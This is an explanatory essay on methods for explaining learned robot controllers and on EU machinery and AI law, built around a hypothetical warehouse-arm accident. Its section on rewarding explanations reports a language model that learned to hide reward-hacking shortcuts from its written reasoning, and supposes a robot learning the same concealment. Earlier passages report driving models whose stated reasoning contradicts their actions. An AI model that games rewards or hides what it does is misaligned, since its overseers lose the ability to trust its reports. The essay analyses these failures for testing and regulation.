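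Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI to a similar standard as people for now, but their comparison of the two gives a reason to require more of robots in one respect. Engineers can run a robot's controller through the same moment again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human driver. To do this, they need the recorded inputs, the exact version of the controller and any random numbers it used. A person usually remembers something without having planned to, but a robot keeps these data only if someone designed it to, so the law has to require them before an accident happens.

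## How explanations of learned control are produced and tested

Even if the maker of the warehouse arm has kept everything engineers need to rerun the accident, they still have to work out from millions of numbers why the arm acted as it did. Their methods differ in how much access to the system they need. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish *model-agnostic* methods, which work on any system that accepts test inputs, from *model-specific* ones, which use its internal structure. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) An outside expert could use a model-agnostic method without seeing the parameters.

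Hummel and colleagues study software that predicts how long intensive care patients will stay. A clinician who doubts the explanation of a prediction can ignore the prediction. But nobody reviews a robot arm's speed before the arm moves, so most explanations of that speed are useful only in testing beforehand or in an investigation afterwards. Both uses require people to know whether the explanation is faithful to how the system chose the speed.

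### Scoring the inputs

*Input attribution* gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For a camera image the result is a *saliency map*, a copy of the picture in which bright patches mark the influential pixels. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the output $f$ would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

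If the detector's map were bright around the worker's sleeve, engineers would have reason to suspect the reflective strips. They would know that the distance estimate was sensitive to the strips, but not how the strips affected it.

Some of these maps turned out to reveal very little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested them by replacing the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A faithful map should then change beyond recognition. Maps from the plain gradient method above did change, but those from two popular refinements, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the trained network. People had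 found such maps convincing, probably because the outline of a bird looks like what a bird classifier ought to use. The check takes little computation and exposes the worst methods, but a map that passes it can still be misleading.

*Shapley values* give more exact scores. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Engineers treat the inputs as the members and the output as the winnings. They also need a baseline for comparison, here an ordinary hand-over with a person 40 centimetres away and a parcel of average weight. On the afternoon of the accident the detector reported two metres, and suppose the parcel was unusually light. The engineers run the controller four times:

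| Distance reading | Parcel weight | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.2 m/s |
| That day's | Baseline | 0.5 m/s |
| Baseline | That day's | 0.3 m/s |
| That day's | That day's | 0.9 m/s |

Changing the distance first adds 0.3 metres per second. Changing it after the weight adds 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, and the same goes for the weight:

$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.5-0.2)+(0.9-0.3)\right] = 0.45$$

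$$\phi_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.3-0.2)+(0.9-0.5)\right] = 0.25$$

The shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. They always add up to the whole change, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

But the calculation leaves out the most important fact about the accident, that the distance reading was wrong. The controller received "two metres" as a number, and the shares would be the same if the worker really had been two metres away. The shares also can't show why the reading was wrong, because the sleeve isn't one of the controller's inputs. To explain how the detector got that distance from the image, engineers would need a second attribution, which would again score pixels.

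The detector's error added 0.6 metres per second to the arm's speed, a figure that is easy to confuse with the error's Shapley share of 0.45. The true distance was 40 centimetres, the same as the baseline, so the third row of the table shows that the arm would have moved at 0.3 metres per second with a correct reading. The Shapley share is smaller than 0.6 because 0.3 of the rise occurs only when both inputs are unusual, and the method splits that part equally between them. Someone who wants to know what difference the error made should use the rerun rather than the share.

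The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the maker compared the accident with an empty aisle, a reading of two metres might hardly affect the speed, and the distance's share could shrink to almost nothing, though the arithmetic would be just as correct. Exact scores also quickly become impractical to compute, since two inputs need four runs but 20 need more than a million, and a camera image has far more than 20 pixels. Programs therefore group pixels into patches and sample some of the possible orders, so the scores become estimates. Many of the runs also use scenes that could never occur, with half the picture from one moment and half from another.

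### Searching for a change that slows the arm

In a *counterfactual search*, a program starts from the recorded input $x$ and looks for the most similar input $x'$ that would have led to an acceptable result:

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \le 0.3 \text{ m/s}$$

Engineers decide which inputs may vary and how to measure similarity. The program tries changes to those inputs and keeps the smallest one that changes the controller's output. The answer might be that a distance reading of 0.8 metres would have been low enough to do so. Anyone with the controller can check this by running it again with the changed reading, so for that one situation the answer is as reliable as the record of the inputs.

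Choosing among counterfactuals is difficult. Either a slightly shorter distance or a much heavier parcel might slow the arm, and which change is smaller depends on how the engineers weigh centimetres against kilograms. The problem is worse with images, because tiny changes to many pixels, too faint for people to see, can completely change a neural network's output. An unrestricted search on the detector may therefore return a picture that produces the right distance but looks identical to the original, which would be a true counterfactual but useless to the worker.

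Engineers can restrict the search to changes that could happen, such as a plain sleeve. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with self-driving cars. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 real driving scenes to see whether the driving models would respond. The same tools could repaint a reflective sleeve as a plain one. But none of the driving models had seen AI-generated images in training, so Foutter and colleagues accept that the results give only a rough indication. A detector might react to traces of the editing instead of the sleeve. In a warehouse, engineers could more simply dress a dummy in each sleeve and stand it in front of the camera.

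### Imitating the controller with a decision tree

A *surrogate model* is a simple, readable model that engineers train to imitate a complex one. They run the controller in many situations, record what it does, and fit a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to the records. For the warehouse arm, the questions might be whether the nearest person is more than 0.8 metres away and then whether the parcel is light, with a speed for each combination of answers. Unlike a counterfactual, a tree covers every situation, which is closer to what a regulator wants.

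Engineers judge the tree by its fidelity, and this figure can hide a disaster. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of all the states the arm gets into are dangerous. Out of a million states, that makes 1,000. A tree that matches the controller in the other 999,000 and is wrong in every dangerous one has a fidelity of

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0 = 99.9\%$$

An arm that computes new movements twice a second does so 7,200 times an hour. If 0.1 per cent of those computations fall in dangerous states, the tree gives people false information about seven times an hour, all in dangerous states. A larger random test wouldn't improve the score, and a test of only 1,000 randomly chosen states would have a 37 per cent chance of including no dangerous ones.

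The obvious remedy is to report fidelity for dangerous states separately. Engineers can also change how the tree is trained. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts DAgger, with the neural network as the expert and the tree as the learner, and gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would have worse consequences. If a mistake in a dangerous state counts a thousand times as much as any other, the 0.1 per cent of states that are dangerous make up about half of the training objective, and a tree that gets them wrong will score badly. The resulting trees were simple enough for a program to prove some of their properties mathematically.

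One of their tests used the video game Pong, and the tree worked from a handful of numbers, such as the position of the ball, instead of the screen image. Relying on such inputs limits the method for robots. A tree is readable if it branches on distances and weights, but in the accident the distance was false. A perfect surrogate for the speed controller would have taken the reading of two metres and correctly predicted a speed of 0.9 metres per second. To capture the detector's error, a surrogate would have to start from the camera image, and people can learn little from a tree that branches on the brightness of individual pixels.

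A proof about the tree applies to the robot only if engineers use the tree instead of the network to control the arm, which may reduce performance.

### Looking inside the network

Engineers with access to the network can study its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A *probe* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To probe the detector, engineers might run thousands of scenes through it, record the activations, label each scene by whether a person was within 0.8 metres, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also works on new scenes, the activations contain that information. A probe might show that the detector's early layers contained the worker's true distance and that later layers lost it.

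A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined five vision-language-action models and found that a probe could identify which kind of instruction each had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet the instruction often made little difference to what the robot did when the scene already suggested a task. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96 per cent of a set of simulated object-handling tasks with no instruction at all. Another, π0.5, carried out a task in 29 of 30 trials after being told not to. The trials are few, but an investigator who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the robot understood the order.

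Engineers have to change something inside a network to find out what it uses. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task, then used them to overwrite its activations while it processed a different scene and instruction. The robot should then have looked for the right object in the new scene if the activations represented the task in general terms, or repeated the old path if they represented places.

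In simulation, π0.5 followed the old path 99.6 per cent of the time and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Two other models followed the old path much less often, at 52.1 and 57.0 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the measure. For GR00T N1.5, it falls from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent if one compares the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commands. The figures also leave out steps in which the movement resembled both paths about equally, which made up 60 per cent of the steps for one model.

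The test on a real arm is easier to interpret. Grant and colleagues used a Universal Robots UR10e running π0.5, which they had trained further on seven table-top tasks. When they transplanted activations from a block-stacking run into runs where the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. The reverse transplant worked in 18 of 26. The arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials without a transplant, and did so once in 48 trials when random numbers of the same overall size replaced the transplanted activations. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, gripping the wrong block if one was there and otherwise nothing.

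Grant and colleagues conclude that these models store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why they fail when someone moves an object slightly. The first claim is well supported for the layers they overwrote. The second is less well supported, because without the transplant the same arm went to the object's new position. In normal use the network evidently updates its target from the camera, at least over that distance. The experiment shows what those layers contain when the link to the camera is cut, but not how often that link fails by itself.

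The method could still help explain the accident. Engineers could run the detector on two images that differ only in the sleeve, then copy activations from the plain-sleeve run into the other run, one layer at a time. If the distance estimate becomes correct after they replace a certain part of a layer, the error passes through that part. This result would be better evidence than a saliency map, but the engineers might still not know which feature of the strips causes the error.

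Researchers also want to list, in words, what a network represents. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. In Grant and colleagues' version, 64 features are active at a time. People look at the moments when a feature is active and try to name it. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

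One way to test such a dictionary is to put the rewritten activations back into the robot and see whether it still works. When the autoencoder averaged over the 50 steps in a batch of movements, it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variation in π0.5's activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The missing variation included the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it. With an autoencoder that handled each step separately, the success rate was 81 per cent in one comparison. In other models, some of the damage came from the way the researchers wrote the activations back, and disappeared when they changed the method. As with the decision tree, a high average score is weak evidence that the description has kept what the robot needs to do its task.

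Naming features can also make a network seem more orderly than it is. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations that Grant and colleagues tried, probably because several features share a concept. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, warn against assuming that a robot controller has cleanly separated features. A robot can succeed at a task without any general grasp of it, so its network may work without a distinct concept of "person" or "too close".

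According to Grant and colleagues, Häon and colleagues (2025) changed how fast a robot moved by holding selected neurons at fixed values. An engineer who could find such neurons in the warehouse arm would know something about how it sets its speed. But neurons that influence speed in tests don't guarantee that the arm will stay below a speed limit.

### Robots that give reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves, using a technique from language models called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In the driving models that Foutter and colleagues trained, the text contains a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right". The model then produces the path for the car to follow. The text appears to be what a court or a worker would want, a reason in plain language written before the action.

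The text a robot produces may be unrelated to how it moves. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". In one scene that Foutter and colleagues edited, a cyclist appears in the road. One model wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Another, Alpamayo 1.5, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

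Researchers first checked 200 examples from the Alpamayo family by hand, comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the written reasoning fitted the scene, and the researchers measured which version's path was closer to a human driver's. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If the reasoning controlled the driving, one would expect the two to improve together more reliably.

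The researchers then used Gemini to check consistency in about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. There were five checks: whether the description fitted the scene, whether the justification followed from the description, whether the manoeuvre followed from the justification, and whether the path matched both the manoeuvre and the justification. The starting model passed all five in 27.7 per cent of scenarios. Training it to drive more accurately raised this to 43.4 per cent. The researchers' own method, which adds a reward for consistency from a second model called Pinocchio, reached 61.4 per cent.

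The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Pinocchio learned from Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also scored the final test, so the driving model had in effect been trained to match its grader's judgments. Gemini did agree with a majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of a smaller sample. On the 66 scenes with painted-in hazards, the new method led to a suitable response for the stated reason in 7.6 per cent of cases, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times better, but it amounts to about five scenes against three.

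Checking for consistency wouldn't have exposed the fault in the warehouse either. Suppose the arm had written, "Nearest person two metres away. Moving at full speed," and then moved at 0.9 metres per second. The justification would have followed from the description, and the movement would have matched the justification. Only the description would have been wrong, and detecting that requires a separate measurement of where the worker was. *Do What You Say* proposes checking at run time whether a robot's actions fit its plan. Such a check could stop an arm that announces it will slow down and then doesn't, but it wouldn't have stopped this one.

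Consistency does not prove that the text caused the movement either. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can compute its movements without using the text and still write text that matches them. Engineers can test this directly by editing the text. If they replace "keep lane" with "turn right" and the car continues straight, the text wasn't controlling its movement. The researchers consider such interventions impractical as a training method, but a testing laboratory would need only a sample of them.

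*Fast ECoT* (2025) reports a simpler experiment of this kind on simulated robot arms. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $i$ steps, forced the model to act at once, and measured how far the resulting action $A_i$ was from the action $A$ that followed the full text:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

A large distance suggests that the missing steps mattered. The distance was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, which means that it chose much the same action anyway. The researchers think this is because they built it from an older model, OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The new model learned to write reasons only later, and it could probably still go directly from image to movement.

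A high score would be weaker evidence than a low one, because cutting a text short gives the model an input unlike those in its training, and that disruption alone might change the action. It would be more convincing if the action changed in the direction the edited text calls for.

### What happens when training rewards the explanation

If makers can train a model to write more consistent reasons, a law that requires good reasons will give them a motive to do so. A recent finding about a language model, not a robot, shows how this can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty also covered the model's written reasoning.

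Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that the model used 61 per cent fewer words associated with shortcuts over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

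This was one small run, and nobody has shown the same effect in a robot. But robots that reason in text use the same kind of network, and engineers increasingly train them with rewards too. A warehouse arm that loses points whenever it writes "moving fast near a person" could learn either to slow down or to leave out the sentence. If slower hand-overs also lose points, the arm would lose fewer points by leaving it out.

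Foutter and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it rewards a match between words and movement and doesn't punish particular words. An arm that wrote "moving slowly" while moving at 0.9 metres per second would lose points. But the reward still depends on what the judging model can detect. Pinocchio was least accurate on the links between the scene, the description and the justification, and on those links a rival method that rewarded agreement with an expert's reasoning did better than theirs. A maker that wants to know whether its robot's reasons are faithful should therefore keep some tests, such as edited sentences and real sleeves, out of training.

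## What European law already requires robots to explain or record

The EU rule closest to an explainability requirement for robots is one item in a list about ergonomics in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation sets the safety conditions for selling machines in the EU. Lawmakers wrote it to replace a 2006 directive after the European Commission, the EU's executive, found gaps in how the older rules covered AI and robotics.

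The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, which the EU's legal database still displays, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed the date within a week. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, also gives 20 January. Machines lawfully sold under the old directive before then may stay on the market, so the rest of the example covers a warehouse arm that its maker sold after that day.

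### Telling operators what the arm will do

Section 1.1.6 of the regulation's Annex III lists ways in which makers must reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress of people who work with a machine, such as leaving them enough room to move. Under point (g), a machine with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". *Self-evolving behaviour* is the regulation's phrase for behaviour that comes from machine learning. People disagree about whether the phrase covers a controller that engineers froze before sale. We assume for now that it does.

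The duty covers only planned actions, so it gives the worker no right to an explanation after the accident. The words "such as" also make "why" just an example of what to communicate, so a maker could argue that announcing the next movement is enough.

The same annex defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and an exposed person as anyone in the machine's danger zone. The worker who takes parcels from the arm probably counts as operating it. The arm could hit a colleague walking past with a trolley just as hard, but that colleague is only an exposed person, so point (g) does not require the arm to communicate with them.

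An announcement at the start of each movement would not have prevented the wrist injury, because the worker was 40 centimetres away and the arm, at 0.9 metres per second, covers that distance in less than half a second. A permanent display might have helped more. If a screen beside the arm had shown "nearest person: 2 metres", the worker could have noticed the error, but only if they were looking at the screen and not at the parcel. People standing next to a robot know roughly how far away they are, so they can catch an error that a check of the robot's own reasoning would miss.

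Point (g) requires the communication to be comprehensible but does not mention whether it must be true. A network that generates made-up, human-sounding reasons for the arm's movements could satisfy the wording. A false message that put someone in danger would probably break other parts of the regulation, but point (g) does not require the maker to test whether the arm's stated reasons are the actual causes of its movements.

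Under the third point of Part B of the annex, the requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must design the machine to approach it as far as possible. A maker could rely on this point by arguing that nobody can yet extract a complete and faithful reason from a network with billions of parameters. The maker of the arm may be unable to explain fully why the controller chose a certain speed, but it can still display the planned speed and the distance estimate behind it. It therefore has no good excuse for an arm that communicates nothing.

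Authorities are unlikely to decide for makers what is technically possible. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), an industry association presented a document on mobile machines whose risk of touching overhead power lines had no ready technical solution. Germany replied that the group could not endorse a particular state of the art, because technology would progress, and the Commission agreed. The same reasoning would apply to explanation methods, so a robot arm built in 2030 would have to meet the state of the art in 2030.

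### Recording how the safety system decided

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to design the control system to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its software-based safety systems. Each piece of data must be kept for a year. The data serve "exclusively" to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the annex. An injured worker cannot use this provision to get the record, although product liability law has its own rules on disclosure.

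The section does not list which data must be recorded. A maker could record only the detector's results, and the entry for that afternoon would then put the nearest person two metres away. An inspector would need the camera image to see that the worker was much closer. Engineers could also use the image to run the detector again with the sleeve changed. But keeping a year of images from every arm takes a lot of storage and means filming the staff all day, which raises questions under data protection law. Until there is an official interpretation, makers have an incentive to record only the results.

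Section 1.2.1 separately requires the control system of every kind of machine to log each version of its safety software uploaded after sale, and to keep that record for five years after the upload. The log would show which version of the detector was running on the day of the accident. But it need not include a copy of the network, so it might not be possible to run that version again.

The recording duty also depends on what counts as a safety system. The European Union defines a *safety function* as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Slowing down near people fits this definition. The detector clearly helps perform that function, since its purpose is to report when someone is close. The speed controller is harder to classify because, although it slows the robot, its maker could describe it as software for moving parcels. If that description is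 accepted, the record might contain the false distance but not the command to move at 0.9 metres per second.

Several rules in Annex III restrict the arm without requiring anyone to explain its behaviour. Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. If the detector's mistake counts as such an error, the arm breaks this rule even if nobody finds out what caused the mistake. Makers must also take account of the constraints on operators who wear protective equipment, which arguably covers reflective sleeves. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. This last rule would not have protected the worker, because the arm was handing over a parcel in the usual place, but much too fast.

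### Which learned systems an outsider must assess

For most machines, the maker carries out the *conformity assessment* itself. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the exceptions, which always need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The list includes safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but the notified body has to assess only that system.

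For the warehouse arm, the notified body would have to assess the detector. It would assess the speed controller, the network that chose 0.9 metres per second, only if that also ensures a safety function. Otherwise no outsider has to examine it. A maker could avoid the procedure by using a conventional sensor and a written program to slow the arm, and leaving only the parcel handling to a learned controller. This might be the best result the rule could have for a worker's safety.

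### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Nearly everything so far depends on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation never defines. In ordinary English it suggests a machine that changes by itself, which would exclude one with a frozen controller. Other passages support this narrow reading. The annex requires makers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a rule about changes to the machine's settings mentions its "learning phase".

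On the broad reading, the phrase covers behaviour that evolved during training, even if training has ended. Intertek (2025) takes this view and expressly includes models frozen after training. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business if the broad reading prevailed. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also reads the phrase as covering AI-based safety systems, but doesn't specifically discuss frozen ones.

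The best evidence is in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs where lawmakers give their reasons, but it is mixed. Recital 55 excludes from third-party assessment any software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first half of this description. But nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't clearly meet the second half, and it is uncertain whether the exclusion applies.

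Recital 54 lists data dependency and opacity among the characteristics that make an outside assessor necessary for these systems. A frozen network has both, and the warehouse arm's detector, which failed because of what its training data contained or lacked, would have failed in the same way if it had never changed after sale. There is also a practical argument for the broad reading. The annex forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules if doing so could lead to hazardous situations. Few makers would risk a person detector that keeps learning under that rule, so the narrow reading would leave very little in the Annex I category.

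For third-party assessment, the broad reading therefore seems better. It is less secure for the duties to communicate and to keep records, because those provisions apply only to machines designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Point (g) also uses the word "intended", which fits a machine whose maker meant it to go on developing. A court could give the phrase the same meaning throughout the regulation, as courts usually do, or it could hold that a robot arm that no longer learns needs assessment by a notified body but doesn't have to announce its movements.

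The Commission has not yet settled the matter. A group of experts has been writing an official guide to the regulation since early 2025. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* described a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. The subgroup's leader had written a base proposal for the others to comment on. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026. One covers parts of section 1.2.1, including the log of software versions but not the record of safety decisions. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October.

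Even a finished guide would not bind anyone. The European Commission confirmed this in the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), and it had told the same group a year earlier that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the two AI entries in Annex I until at least 24 months after the guidance was complete, arguing that nobody had finally clarified what the entries meant. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that assessment by a notified body was crucial for machines that rely on AI for safety. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, possibly because the entries affected few of their members. A representative of the European standards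 bodies had told the expert group in April 2025 that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines.

A company that sells a learned person detector as a separate product may need a notified body even on the narrow reading. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, and their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In 2025, a participant asked whether delays in writing the standards would bring an exemption, and the European Commission answered that this would not be legally possible. The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that makers build into their own robots, like the one in the warehouse arm.

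### What the AI Act would have added

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains more explicit duties to explain. Its strictest rules apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. If Article 13 applied to the arm, the warehouse would receive this information, and the worker would see it only if the warehouse passed it on. Instructions that mentioned poor performance with reflective clothing could have prevented the accident, even if they did not explain what happens inside the network.

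Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. A supervisor cannot oversee each movement of an arm that reaches a person in under half a second, but can see it speed up near someone in the morning and switch it off before the afternoon. To do that, the supervisor has to know how the arm normally behaves.

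The only article that gives an individual a right to an explanation is Article 86. It has several conditions:

1. The deployer has taken a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the management of workers. Systems for critical infrastructure are excepted.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
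4. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Anyone who meets these conditions can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

A broken wrist affects a person's health, but the claim fails at the first condition because the warehouse took no decision about the worker that afternoon. The arm turned sensor readings into a movement, and no manager read its output and acted on it. The Machinery Regulation does use the term "decision-making process" for what a safety system computes, but Article 86 expressly requires a decision by the deployer. The claim would also fail at the second condition, because controlling a robot arm does not by itself bring a system within Annex III.

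The result would be different if the warehouse fed the arm's hand-over times into software that rates its staff and cut the worker's hours because of a low score. Evaluating workers is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the worker could demand an explanation for the lost hours, though still not for the broken wrist.

### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

The AI Act as first passed would have required a machine with a high-risk safety system to comply with both the Act and machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, ends this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The only articles of the Act that still apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are Article 6(1), which classifies it; Article 60a, on tests in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with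 transition and review. Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not apply. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), machinery law becomes the "primary framework" for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which let it amend certain parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply "by 2 August 2028", so the Commission could choose an earlier date.

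Until then, the maker of the warehouse arm has to comply with the Machinery Regulation as it stands. The Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, where many EU product rules still apply, likewise concluded that the change brings no immediate new obligations for all machinery. If the Commission is late, the gap will last longer, because Articles 13 and 14 won't take effect for machinery automatically. Under a transitional rule, until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, a maker can show that it meets Annex III by following the relevant official standards written for the AI Act.

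Some robots stay under the AI Act. A surgical robot sold as a medical device stays if its AI qualifies as high-risk, because medical devices remain in Section A. A household robot with Wi-Fi may also stay, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the law on radio equipment, which remains in Section A. The move does not affect uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

| System | Where its high-risk AI requirements come from | When they apply |
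|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm with a learned person detector | Machinery Regulation, with additions by the Commission | 20 January 2027 for the existing text, by 2 August 2028 for the additions |
| Surgical robot sold as a medical device | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that uses a robot's data to rate workers | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

Whether the additions will cover the arm depends partly on the dispute about frozen models. Under Article 6(1), a safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the machine requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector is not self-evolving, Part A of Annex I does not apply to it, and a maker could argue that the new requirements don't either. Lawmakers chose the term "self-evolving" in 2023 to determine who assesses a machine, but it may also affect who gets an explanation in 2028.

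The additions might apply to the speed controller too. Regulation 2026/1744 also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A recital adds that systems meant solely for performance or automation have no safety function. The controller's purpose is to move parcels, which suggests it is not a safety component. But its failure can break a wrist, and the new definition requires only one of the two conditions, whereas *Regulation 2023/1230* requires both.

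Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who advise machine makers, recommend that companies start assessing and documenting which of their AI functions are safety components. A maker that does this honestly would at least have to record what happens to people nearby if the speed controller fails.

The requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law leave out Articles 86 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 86 would not have helped explain the arm's movements. Omitting Article 26 matters more to workers in practice, because it requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. If machinery had stayed in Section A and the arm's detector had counted as high-risk, the warehouse would have had to tell the worker about the detector before switching the arm on. After the move, the AI Act no longer requires this for the arm, and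 nothing instructs the Commission to add the duty to machinery law.

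## Explanation for regulators who must approve the machine

Before an arm with a learned person detector goes on sale, a notified body may have to assess the detector under the Machinery Regulation. The body's engineers are used to assessing conventional safety controllers. They start from a hazard, such as the arm hitting a hand, and identify the safety function meant to prevent it, such as stopping the arm when someone breaks a light beam. Then they work out how that function could fail.

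They go through the hardware part by part. Suppose the light sensor fails dangerously twice in ten million hours, the logic unit once, and the switch that cuts the motor's power once. The arm won't stop if any of the three fails, so the rates add up to four dangerous failures in ten million hours, or $4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. This design would just pass, because one way to meet the minimum in the main safety standard for industrial robots is to stay below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$, according to KEBA's interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

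Code does not wear out as hardware does, so assessors treat it differently. They trace each safety requirement to the lines that implement it, and when a test fails, they follow the program back to the faulty condition. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, calls such a fault a *systematic failure*. It has a definite cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing, for example, the design or how the product is made or used.

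With a learned detector, the assessor can still calculate failure rates for the chips and cameras, but can't trace the requirement to a line of code, because nobody wrote a rule for recognising a sleeve. The hardware tables don't give a failure rate for the detector either, because no part of it broke on the day of the accident. Given the same image, it would have made the same mistake on the day it left the factory. How often it fails depends on how often such images occur in warehouses.

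### Counting hours without a failure

An assessor who cannot trace the logic can still run the arm and count failures. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

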